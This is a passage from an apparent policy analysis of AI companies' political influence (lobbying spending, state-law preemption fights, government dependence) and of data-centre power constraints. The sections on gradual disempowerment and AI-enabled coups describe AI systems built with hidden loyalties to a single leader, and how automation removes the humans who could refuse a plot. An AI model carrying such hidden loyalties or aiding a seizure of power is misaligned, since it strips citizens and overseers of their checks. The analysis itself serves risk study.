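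Legislators' behaviour over the next two years will be better evidence than any of these statements. If members from safe seats drop bills on AI after a super PAC threatens them with a primary challenger, the $8 million spent on Bores may have bought influence over them. The super PAC doesn't have to spend anything on a threat unless a member defies it, and members who remember a colleague's defeat may never find out whether the money caused it.

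## Political influence that does not need votes

An organisation can change what a government does without changing who wins elections. It can lobby officials, supply them with expertise, make the government depend on its services, or seize power unlawfully. Each of these routes requires the consent of some people other than voters. Lobbying has cost AI companies little and had mixed results. They could gain more influence if governments depend on them, but this dependence has also exposed the companies to government pressure.

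### Whose consent each route needs

Lobbying means contacting legislators or officials to influence their decisions. An organisation supplies expertise when it answers officials' technical questions, helps draft rules or tests products for them. A government depends on an organisation when it could not easily replace a service the organisation provides. An unlawful seizure of power overrides the constitution, usually by force or by ignoring an election result or a court ruling.

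| Route | Gatekeeper | Ceiling | Price | Delay | Way round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | Legislators and senior officials | Their limited time | Millions of dollars a year | Months, or years for a new law | Another branch of government |
| Expertise | Officials who choose their advisers | The questions officials cannot answer themselves | Specialists' salaries | Often years to earn trust | Voluntary industry standards |
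| Dependence | Officials who award and renew contracts | The work the state will hand over | A service good enough to win contracts | Years, until switching is hard | Serving firms the state relies on |
| Unlawful seizure | Soldiers, police and civil servants | The number who will obey | Prison or worse if it fails | Long preparation, then hours or days | AI systems that do their work |

An AI company can use the first three routes openly. A covert operation can lobby through a front group, but US law requires agents of foreign governments to register. An AI agent acting for itself would struggle to get a meeting with a minister, though some officials already ask chatbots for advice.

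### What AI companies spend on lobbying

Companies that lobby the US federal government must report their spending every quarter. Between July and September 2026 Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, reported $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Each figure was a company record. The three add up to $5.79 million, but the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, put the total at about $7.5 million. Infobae attributes the gap to Nvidia using a definition of lobbying from tax law while the other two use one from lobbying law. The lower total is safer because anyone can check it against the filings.

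Anthropic's lobbying has grown quickly. The company first registered to lobby in 2023 and spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter of that year, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). Older technology companies still spend as much or more. UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026) reports that Apple spent $3.1 million in the third quarter of 2026, that Google regularly spends over $3 million a quarter, and that Microsoft has spent at least $2 million every quarter since 2021.

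These sums are tiny for such companies. Anthropic spent about $1 on lobbying for every $8,000 of revenue it reported that quarter. Gordon Tullock, the economist behind the contest formula, asked in 1972 why companies spend so little on politics when government decisions are worth so much to them. One answer is that lobbyists can buy only a chance to make their case. Another is that officials have little time to hear them.

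Federal filings also do not cover lobbying in the states, election spending or most advertising aimed at the public. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) reports that an affiliate of the Leading the Future network announced a $10 million advertising campaign for a single national AI rule. That is more than the three companies together reported spending on lobbying in their record quarter.

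### What lobbying achieves

A filing shows that a company lobbied on a bill but not whether it got what it wanted. The filing may not even show whether the company supported the bill, as Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out. Political scientists and economists have tried to measure the results of lobbying in other ways.

Studies of lobbying show most clearly that money and connections help people get access to politicians. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman (2016) ran an experiment in which a political group asked congressional offices for meetings. When the group revealed that the attendees were donors, senior policymakers made themselves available three to four times as often. In *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012) found that lobbyists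 who had once worked for a senator lost about 24% of their revenue when that senator left office, so clients had evidently been paying for the connection as well as the lobbyist's knowledge.

Access often fails to change policy. In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues in Washington and found that the better-funded side did not reliably win. Defenders of existing policy usually won, because a proposal for change has to get through many more decisions.

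Lobbying can be profitable even if it rarely changes the outcome. Kang (2016), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, estimated that spending had a very small effect on whether a policy passed but earned companies an average return of over 130%. Suppose a clause in a bill is worth $1 billion to a company, and $2 million of lobbying raises the clause's chance of passing by half a percentage point. The company gains $5 million on average, before subtracting the cost of lobbying, although the lobbying makes no difference 199 times out of 200.

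Nvidia appears to have gained more from lobbying than most companies. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that after months of lobbying by its chief executive, Jensen Huang, the Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, but none had shipped, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China.

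In November 2026 a scandal over Nvidia's ties to a customer accused of supplying restricted chips to China led members of both parties to seek tighter controls. Nvidia, which had relied on Huang's relationship with Trump, began looking for Democratic lobbyists. An organisation that wins a favour from one official can lose it when that official leaves or others take an interest.

### The attempt to override state AI laws

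In the United States, a federal law can override state laws on the same subject, which lawyers call preemption. Much of the AI industry wants Congress to use this power so that companies face one set of rules instead of 50. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, 131 of which became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

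| Date | Attempt | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | A ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, in the budget bill | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| Late 2025 | An override in the annual defence bill | Congress left it out |
| December 2025 | An executive order against state AI laws | Trump signed it, but an order cannot override a state law |
| March 2026 | A White House plan for a federal law | No law by December |
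| April 2026 | A federal challenge to Colorado's AI law | Colorado replaced the law before a court ruled |
| July 2026 | A proposed federal agency statement that some state laws conflict with federal rules | Still a proposal in late November |
| July 2026 | The FRONTIER Act, a bill from members of both parties | Under revision to keep stricter state laws |

The Senate voted 99-1 to remove the moratorium on the first attempt, even though the budget bill containing it needed only a simple majority. To receive broadband grants, states would have had to agree not to enforce AI laws. *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a statement from the Democratic side of the Senate Commerce Committee, reports that 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general opposed the moratorium. According to Axios (2025), some Republican senators thought their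 own states had valuable AI rules. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee abandoned a compromise with Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter, and moved to strike the moratorium from the bill.

The 99–1 vote understates how many senators wanted a moratorium. MeriTalk reports that Cruz himself voted to remove it, presumably because he knew he had lost. But Transformer's *A deal not worth making* argues that supporters could not find even 50 votes, and that later attempts would probably need 60.

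Trump then tried to act without Congress. His order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. It also told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" laws within 90 days and withhold some broadband money from the states that had them. But the executive branch has no power to preempt state laws, as Roll Call's *What to watch from Trump's national AI standard* (2026) notes. National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* reports that as of May 2026 the Commerce Department's list had stalled, as had steps the order required from two other agencies.

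The order's best result came in Colorado. In April, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block a state law against discrimination by algorithms. The Justice Department moved to join the case, its first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). On 14 May, Colorado's governor signed a weaker replacement. The privacy group EPIC says the new version drops many important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The lawsuit may have helped, but Colorado's legislature had already delayed the original law in 2025, so it might have weakened the law anyway.

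Other states continued to regulate AI. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI bill that the CCIA had asked him to veto. In August the Justice Department backed xAI again, this time against a Minnesota ban on software that makes fake nude images of real people, according to The New Republic's *Trump’s DOJ and Elon Musk Think AI Has a Right to Turn*.

In June 2026, two members of Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft bill that would stop states for three years from regulating how companies build AI. In exchange, the largest developers would have to publish safety plans and admit independent auditors every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). They introduced a version of the draft as the FRONTIER Act in July.

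After the midterms gave Democrats control of the House from January, Trahan proposed on 19 November that the bill should override only state laws weaker than its own rules. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte had not agreed to this and that Trahan might go ahead without him. Most bills will still need some Republican votes in the Senate.

By early December 2026, no federal law or court ruling had overridden state AI laws. The attempt failed mainly because it needed so many people's agreement, and the governors and attorneys general who stood to lose authority could talk to senators in their own party. Delay also hurt it. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a technology policy group, said in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) that preemption gets harder the longer Congress waits, as states adopt more laws that differ from one another. Doug Fiefia, a Republican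 legislator from Utah, objected even to a short freeze on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

The industry did better at keeping federal rules light. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which favours stricter regulation, said the industry had resoundingly lost the fight over state laws but still had a good quarter because little else had changed. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026), which relays the *Financial Times*, reports that she credits much of this to lobbying. Her account fits the finding of Baumgartner and colleagues that lobbyists defend existing policy more easily than they change it. But Congress passes few major laws, and AI companies disagree about regulation, so it is unclear how much of the inaction they caused.

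### Supplying officials with expertise

Legislators have small staffs and must vote on hundreds of subjects. In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), Hall and Deardorff argue that lobbyists mostly give research, drafts and advice to legislators who already agree with them. On this view, lobbying helps allies get more done rather than changing what they believe.

AI makes this help much cheaper. A small charity, or a legislator who no longer wants to rely on lobbyists, can now ask a chatbot to draft a bill or summarise 300 pages of evidence. Officials' time limits how much of this work has any effect, as it does with floods of public comments. PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025) reports that more than 500 organisations lobbied the federal government on AI in the first half of 2025, so an AI company competes with many others for officials' time.

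An AI company knows things about its unreleased models that outsiders cannot easily learn, because only its staff have tested those models. If a regulator asks the company which safety tests the law should require, the company might recommend tests it already passes and sincerely believe they are the best ones. The regulator could not easily detect this bias without experts of its own.

The US government has some independent advice on AI. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google under voluntary agreements, and Obernolte and Trahan's draft would have given it $300 million over three years. That money would pay for more independent advice, but while the agreements remain voluntary, the center still depends on companies' willingness to share their models.

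### Governments that depend on AI companies

A supplier gains influence over a government when ending their relationship would hurt the government more than the supplier. Albert Hirschman made this argument about trade between countries in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). An AI supplier's threat to leave would matter little to a ministry that could replace it in a week, but the ministry would have to take the threat seriously if replacement took a year and pensions went unpaid in the meantime.

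Government contracts give companies credibility with other buyers as well as money. According to PYMNTS, Tony Samp, a lobbyist whose clients include OpenAI, told the *Financial Times* that the US government could buy a lot of new technology and that its approval reassures other buyers. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Even the full $200 million is only about 1% of what Anthropic now earns in a quarter, but a company that the military trusts can more easily sell to banks and hospitals.

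A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic in early 2026 showed both sides' influence. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on using it for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human control. In late February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which threatened its sales to other defence contractors. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours.

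The order also showed that the government depended on Claude, since Trump gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Anthropic had enough influence to delay Claude's removal but not to impose its terms. It therefore turned to the courts, whose judges neither side could simply replace. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

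The government also has power over AI companies that don't sell to it. In June 2026 it used export controls to halt the launch of Anthropic's Fable model over cybersecurity concerns. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) links this step to the rise in lobbying on rules for new models. A company whose launch is halted loses sales immediately, and its customers and investors cannot authorise it to go ahead.

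States can try to reduce their dependence on AI suppliers. The Trump administration asked Congress for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. Owning data centres would make it easier to change suppliers, but the government would still need a model to run in them. National Law Review reports that in May 2026 the administration was also considering an order that could limit companies' efforts to block government use of their models.

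Competition has the largest effect on how much influence a company gains by refusing to supply a government. OpenAI's quick agreement weakened Anthropic's refusal because it gave the government another supplier. If one company's AI became far better than its rivals', the government could not switch without falling behind other countries, so the company would have more influence. The government might also be more tempted to take the company over.

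### How votes could lose force while remaining legal

Dependence could eventually change whom a government needs. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their societies without any sudden takeover, because institutions would need them less and less. The part of the argument about states runs roughly as follows:

1. States heed their citizens partly because they need their labour, taxes, and service as soldiers and officials.
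2. AI and robots could come to do most of this work, and taxes on AI companies could replace taxes on wages.
3. A state that no longer needed its citizens would therefore have less reason to heed them.
4. The remaining reasons, such as law, habit and fear of unrest, might be too weak to replace it.
5. Votes could therefore lose much of their force while remaining perfectly legal.

Elections would continue in such a country, but voters could do little to a government that ignored them. For example, if a third of all workers go on strike in an economy that runs on human labour, output falls by about a third. If people produced only 5% of output and machines the rest, the same strike would reduce output by less than 2%, and the government could wait until the strikers gave up.

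The first premise has some historical support. In 1918, after millions of men had served in the First World War and women had replaced them in factories, Britain gave the vote to almost all men over 21 and most women over 30. More than four-fifths of US federal revenue comes from personal income and payroll taxes, so the government would lose most of its revenue if citizens stopped earning. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) found that oil-rich states tended to be less democratic, and one explanation he tested is that they need less tax from their people.

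The change can happen without anyone planning it, because ministries save money by replacing clerks with software and look wasteful if they refuse. Kulveit and colleagues add that changes in the economy, culture and the state could reinforce one another. Companies that earned most of the country's income would have more to spend on influencing the state, and people who got their news and companionship from AI might not object.

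### Objections to the argument

Pensioners are hard to reconcile with the first premise. Most do no paid work, few could serve as soldiers, and many receive more from the state than they pay in, yet governments court them because they vote. A defender of the argument can reply that working people protect pensioners because they expect to retire one day themselves. If nobody worked, there would be no workers to protect everyone else.

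Courts and constitutions also restrain governments that want to ignore the public. In the dispute with the Pentagon, a judge temporarily blocked some of the government's measures, and Trump could not abolish state AI laws by order. But judges rely on officials to carry out their rulings. If those officials were AI systems that obeyed the president, a ruling against him might have no effect. However, a legislature might not let the president choose whom such systems obey.

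Citizens could also own some of the machines that replaced them. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, and a similar fund could hold shares in AI companies. People would then have an income without a job and could spend some of it on politics. The richest tenth of American households now own roughly nine-tenths of household-held shares, so most people would need a change in the law to benefit much, and the state could later repeal that law. The objection is therefore strongest if citizens act while the state still needs their work.

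Wealth that does not come from ordinary work has not always destroyed democracy. Norway found large oil reserves in 1969 and remained democratic. Przeworski and Limongi (1997), in *Modernization*, found that between 1950 and 1990 no democracy fell in a country richer than Argentina had been in 1975. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed countries over long periods and disputed the claim that oil made them less democratic.

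These cases weaken the claim that a state neglects its people whenever it finds another source of income. They cannot test the rest of the argument, because even Norway still needed teachers, police officers and taxpayers. No state has yet managed without most of its people's work, and if some tasks remain hard to automate, that may not change for a long time. The argument is a good reason to expect weaker pressure on governments, but not to expect democracy to end.

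### Seizing power with fewer people

A small group might stage a coup while votes still matter. Past coups needed many people to cooperate, or at least to stand aside. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow, but elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament and the coup collapsed within three days. In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers avoided using force, and within hours 190 legislators got in and voted unanimously to end martial law.

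The Korean legislators' votes mattered because enough soldiers and officials were unwilling to ignore them. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove this protection, and describes three dangers. The head of a state or company could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to them. Someone could secretly build such loyalty into systems that others trusted. Or a few people could have sole access to AI far better at strategy or weapons design than anyone else's.

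A simple calculation shows why numbers matter. Suppose that a plot needs 200 people, and each has a 2% chance of refusing and raising the alarm. The chance that nobody does is

$$0.98^{200} \approx 0.018,$$

or less than 2%. If AI systems did most of the work and the plot needed only ten people, the chance would be $0.98^{10}$, or about 82%. Real people's choices are not independent, since one officer's refusal encourages others, but this makes a large human force even less reliable for the plotters.

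The plotters would still need AI systems that could run a government or an armed force reliably, and militaries usually take years to adopt new equipment. Today's armies depend on people to drive, guard and repair things. A private company would also have to overcome an armed state, unless the company had first outgrown the rest of the economy. The danger is greatest from a group that already holds high office, because it could acquire the systems lawfully and misuse them later.

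Automation would also create new gatekeepers, because the decision whether to obey an order would pass from soldiers to whoever trained, inspected and controlled the AI. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers make AI systems refuse to help with coups, that independent experts check them for hidden loyalties, and that no single person control the most capable ones. An army could, for example, require its AI systems to follow the law rather than a named commander. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was partly about whether a supplier may build refusals into what it sells. A company that can refuse unlawful government orders can also refuse lawful ones, so a legislature may prefer to set the restrictions itself.

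### Whether those who would lose could work together

Almost everyone would lose from a coup, including most generals, legislators and company directors. So they have good reason to agree on safeguards early, while nobody knows who might be able to seize power. Safeguards become harder to agree on once one group has a clear lead, because its members then have something to gain from refusing.

People who would resist a coup alongside a thousand others may stay at home if they think they would be alone. Naunihal Singh (2014) argues in *Seizing Power* that soldiers tend to join the side they expect to win, so plotters try to make success look inevitable. AI could help opponents spread reliable news and organise quickly, but whoever controlled the communications network could use AI to watch them. Machines loyal to the plotters would also not change sides if the coup began to fail.

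Coordinating against a gradual loss of influence is hard because each company gains from automating jobs, and each country fears falling behind if it alone holds back. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people's shared interest in keeping control would overcome these pressures. Critics reply that people would notice themselves losing jobs and influence, and would demand protection while their votes still had an effect.

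The campaign against the moratorium on state AI laws gives the critics some support. Governors and attorneys general from both parties defended their authority, joined by groups that normally oppose each other, such as the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress. They defeated the proposal within weeks. But they were opposing a particular clause before a scheduled vote, and opponents of a ministry that replaces a few hundred clerks each year may never get such a vote.

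## Electric power for AI data centres

A large data centre is a specific project that opponents can vote against. It needs land, permits and as much electricity as a city, and local voters, state officials or the electricity company may reject it. Electricity is cheap compared with AI chips, so a higher price barely affects an AI company, but waiting for a grid connection can cost it billions of dollars. Campaigns and covert operations that rent AI models need so little power that such refusals and delays are unlikely to stop them.

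### Energy and capacity

A site's capacity is the rate at which it can use electricity, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, or 1,000 MW). Energy is the amount it uses over time, in megawatt-hours (MWh) or terawatt-hours (TWh, or a million MWh). A bakery oven that draws 20 kilowatts uses 200 kilowatt-hours in a ten-hour day. Running it for 20 hours doubles the energy but requires no extra capacity. The bakery needs more capacity only if it runs a second oven at the same time.

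Grid operators have to meet demand at the busiest moment of the year. A region can therefore produce plenty of energy over a year and still lack capacity on a hot August evening.

Announced capacity is what a company says it will build, contracted capacity is what a utility has agreed to supply, and connected capacity is what a site can draw today. The gaps between them can be very large. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, reports in *AI energy use* that OpenAI's Stargate project was on course for more than 9 GW by 2029 but had only 0.3 GW running in April 2026.

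### From an empty site to a running data centre

A developer first secures land and applies for a grid connection. In Texas, most large projects had to put up $50,000 per megawatt by July 2026 to enter the next grid study, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). That is $50 million for a 1 GW site. Under draft rules described in National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026), a project that withdrew would get back a fifth of what remained after paying the utility's costs.

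The grid operator then studies whether its lines and power stations could serve the site when demand is highest, even if some equipment failed. Each new site changes the results for nearby sites, so Texas plans to study requests of 75 MW or more in batches. If the result is favourable, the developer and the utility agree on what to build and who pays. The utility may need new lines, a substation and transformers to change the voltage, and somebody may have to build a power station. The data centre also needs building permits, and usually air permits for any generators.

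Building a data centre is often quicker than supplying it with power. *Energy and AI* (2025), from the International Energy Agency (IEA), estimates that a data centre takes two to three years to build, while a transmission line in a rich country takes four to eight. The IEA's *Building the Future Transmission Grid* (2025) reported waits of up to four years for large transformers. Renewable power projects take one to five years, according to TechRadar's *Power demands at AI data centers set to double by 2030*, which summarises the IEA's latest outlook. In Northern Virginia, the world's largest data-centre market, the wait for power had reached seven years in some cases by March 2025, according to *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

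| What a site may have to wait for | Time |
|---|---|
| Construction of the data centre | 2–3 years |
| Large transformer | Up to 4 years |
| Renewable power project | 1–5 years |
| New transmission line | 4–8 years |
| Grid power in Northern Virginia | Up to 7 years |

Many of these steps can run at the same time, so the slowest one sets the opening date. A site next to a substation with spare capacity may not need a new line, so it could open years before a similar site 50 miles away.

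### How much power data centres use

The world's data centres used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That was 17% more than in 2024, and consumption by AI-focused sites grew by 50%. The IEA projected that the total would reach 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of world demand. It raised that projection to 1,000 TWh in its November 2026 outlook, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

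The world's data centres use 485 TWh a year, an average of 55 GW, which is roughly half their capacity of about 120 GW. This is partly because operators fill new buildings with servers gradually and often ask for larger connections than they need at first.

AI data centres are growing much faster than other data centres. The IEA uses satellite images to track 93 data centres designed for AI. Their capacity rose from under 2 GW to about 17 GW in the two years to September 2026, and will reach about 50 GW if their owners complete them all.

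Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates how much power the largest sites could already draw in November. The estimates exclude cooling and other non-computing equipment, which adds about 14% at a typical AI site.

| Site | Main user or owner | Operating capacity |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Anthropic and Amazon | 1,037 MW |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | xAI | 946 MW |
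| Stargate Abilene, Texas | OpenAI | 824 MW |

For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. The record for electric power at a single AI data centre site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

*Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit* (Casper, 2026) reports that Texas had requests for 474 GW of grid connections, about 90% of it for data centres, while the state's record peak demand is 91 GW. In New York, large users were seeking more than 12 GW, according to *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026). The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* gives a worldwide figure of over 2,500 GW, but this also includes wind farms, solar farms and batteries, so much of it is future supply.

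Most of the Texas requests will probably never become data centres. A developer that wants one 500 MW site might apply in four places, which adds 2,000 MW to the queue. Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the state's utility commission, said "a lot of that load will not actually come here" (Kern, 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*). But if developers built even a fifth of the requested load, the new sites could draw 95 GW, more than the whole state now draws at its peak.

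### What doubling the price of power would do

A site that draws 1 GW all year uses 8.76 TWh. At an assumed $60 per megawatt-hour, its annual bill is

$$8.76 \text{ million MWh} \times \$60 \approx \$526 \text{ million}.$$

Epoch AI estimates that a 1 GW data centre owned by a large American cloud company would cost $8.5 billion a year in total. Most of this is the cost of buying servers and network equipment, spread over their working lives. Epoch assumes that power costs $83.40 per megawatt-hour and that servers run at 71% of capacity on average. Including cooling, the site would use about 7.1 TWh of electricity a year, which would cost about $590 million, or 7% of the total.

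| Price of power | Annual power bill | Total annual cost | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| As modelled | $0.6 billion | $8.5 billion | – |
| Twice as high | $1.2 billion | $9.1 billion | 7% |
| Five times as high | $3.0 billion | $10.9 billion | 28% |

If the servers lasted only three years, the total would rise to about $13 billion, so an AI company should worry more about its chips becoming obsolete than about its power bill.

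If a fully equipped site stands idle for lack of power, its owner still bears almost all of its other costs of $7.9 billion a year, or about $660 million a month. One idle month therefore costs more than a year's electricity. A company can avoid much of this cost by ordering its chips later, but then it loses the revenue they would have earned. This explains why CSIS found that developers cared far more about how soon they could get power than about its price.

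### Whether power is the binding constraint

CSIS argued in 2025 that power was holding back American AI companies more than chips were, because the largest cloud companies could not get enough electricity for the chips they already had. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said late that year that his company had chips in storage because it lacked buildings with power to put them in. Anthropic expected the US AI industry to need at least 50 GW by 2028, and called this a significant challenge for a country whose electricity demand had grown by less than 1% a year for two decades.

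Others think AI companies can solve the problem with money. Anson Ho and three colleagues at Epoch AI argued in a December 2025 newsletter that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. The cost model supports them, since a company that can afford $8.5 billion a year for a site can pay several times the usual price for its power. The growth of the largest sites also counts against a fixed cap, because AI companies could not have opened three sites of over 800 MW if the grid and private generators had no more power to supply.

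The two sides are partly talking about different things. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) argues that America has enough electricity for its data centres but struggles to deliver it to them. A company can therefore find affordable power somewhere and still wait years for it at its preferred site. The wait lowers the company's output now but does not cap what it can eventually build.

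Electric power limits a company only when it has more chips than its powered buildings can hold. Nadella's remark suggests that Microsoft was short of power in 2025. Since then, the fast memory that AI chips need has become scarce, and the IEA expects the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. Some companies may therefore run short of chips while others still lack power.

AI companies have grown fast, but they might have grown faster with quicker grid connections, so their growth doesn't show whether electric power limits them. The IEA thinks shortages of power equipment and chips have made the highest forecasts for the next few years less likely, but that growth could be faster after 2030, once manufacturers have expanded.

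### Generating power on site

A company that cannot wait for a grid connection can generate power at the data centre, usually from natural gas. In Memphis, xAI rented gas generators small enough to move by road because connecting to the grid would have taken too long. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) found that plans for the largest projects announced in 2025 mostly included a power supply separate from the grid.

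Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* gives an older estimate of $3.5 billion for a gas plant to power a 1 GW site. But generators break down and need maintenance, and the power an AI site draws can swing by half the site's capacity within a second. The IEA calculates that a site relying on its own gas needs 30–70% more generating capacity than its demand. If the $3.5 billion excludes this reserve, the plant would cost $4.6–6 billion. If opening a month earlier is worth $660 million, the plant would then pay for itself by letting a finished site open seven to nine months earlier.

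A data centre that generates its own power from gas may not open earlier. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, and by the end of that year the largest makers had sold most of their output for the next few years. The IEA doubts that on-site gas is necessarily quicker for large numbers of data centres. When it checked American projects by satellite, only about a fifth had begun clearing land or building.

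By August 2026, American developers had plans for about 180 GW of gas plants linked to data centres, according to TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*. The IEA estimates that on-site gas will supply only 15–27 GW of data-centre demand by 2030, mostly in the United States. The figures are not directly comparable because some of the 180 GW may feed the public grid, but many of the planned plants will not be running by 2030.

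### Using the existing grid better

Grids have spare capacity most of the time, because operators build them to meet peak demand, which occurs for only a few hours a year. A data centre that agrees to use less power in those hours can often connect sooner. Norris and colleagues estimated in *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025) that US grids could take on 76 GW of new demand if the new users gave up 0.25% of their yearly consumption, or 126 GW if they gave up 1%.

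For a 1 GW site with annual costs of $8.5 billion, losing 1% of its output wastes about $85 million a year, roughly the cost of four idle days. Rob Gramlich, a grid consultant, told Fortune (2026) that some data centres would have to choose between waiting years for full service and accepting interruptions. On these figures, most should accept the interruptions. A training run can pause and resume, so it tolerates them better than a hospital's chatbot does, though a company with several sites could send the chatbot's work elsewhere for an hour.

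Batteries let a site keep working while it draws less from the grid. Running 1 GW for four hours takes 4 GWh of storage, which would cost $800 million at an illustrative $200 per kilowatt-hour. That much storage would cover a summer evening but not a week of freezing weather, and the site would still need power to recharge the batteries. The IEA expects data centres to have 20–25 GW of batteries by 2030, partly to smooth sudden swings in their demand.

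A company can also split its computing between sites so that no single grid has to supply all the power. Epoch AI has described how a developer could spread a 10 GW training run over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but it expects companies to build single sites of several gigawatts first.

### Sites abroad and better chips

Some developers have looked for power in other countries. IFP, an American think tank, described a proposal for a 5 GW campus in Brazil to do AI work that the United States lacked the power for. Developers who build abroad avoid waiting for the grid but need permission from two governments, because the United States controls exports of its best AI chips. The United States and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for a huge campus in Abu Dhabi in May 2025, but American officials did not approve large chip sales to the Emirati company G42 until November.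 A site abroad may also be less safe, since armed forces or militants have targeted data centres in conflict zones.

Epoch AI estimates that the energy efficiency of chips improves by about 40% a year, so a site that replaced all its chips after two years could do almost twice as much computing on the same power connection. The site would have to buy the new chips, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that the computing hardware for 1 GW costs $30 billion, out of $44 billion for the whole site.

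Gains in efficiency have not reduced the total demand for power. In 2025 the power needed to train the most advanced models was doubling every year even though chips were becoming 40% more energy-efficient each year, which implies that the computing used for training grew about 2.8 times a year. Energy use per task has fallen faster than chip improvements alone would explain, by at least a factor of ten a year according to the IEA. But people are giving AI harder jobs, such as making videos or acting as agents, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text reply.

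### Data centres in orbit

Solar panels in the right orbit receive sunlight almost all the time, and a satellite needs no grid connection. In November 2025 the start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying an Nvidia AI chip. Google planned to test its own chips on two satellites in early 2027, and in January 2026 SpaceX asked US regulators to let it launch up to a million satellites for computing.

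The main obstacle to orbital data centres is the cost of launching them. Suppose an orbital data centre weighs 20 kilograms for each kilowatt it supplies to its chips. A one-gigawatt centre would then weigh 20,000 tonnes, several times what the world's rockets put into orbit in 2025. At $1,500 a kilogram, which is near the bottom of recent list prices, launching it would cost $30 billion, about ten times what the modelled site on the ground spends on electricity in five years. Paying that much would be worthwhile only to avoid a wait of almost four years.

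At $200 a kilogram, the launches would cost $4 billion, about as much as a six-month delay. Google's researchers thought prices might fall that far by the mid-2030s. Even then, the satellites would need large radiators, because there is no air in space to carry heat away, and technicians could not easily replace a failed chip. A company would also depend on rocket makers and on the regulators who license launches and radio signals. Data centres in orbit are therefore unlikely to relieve a power shortage this decade.

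### Towns and states that refuse

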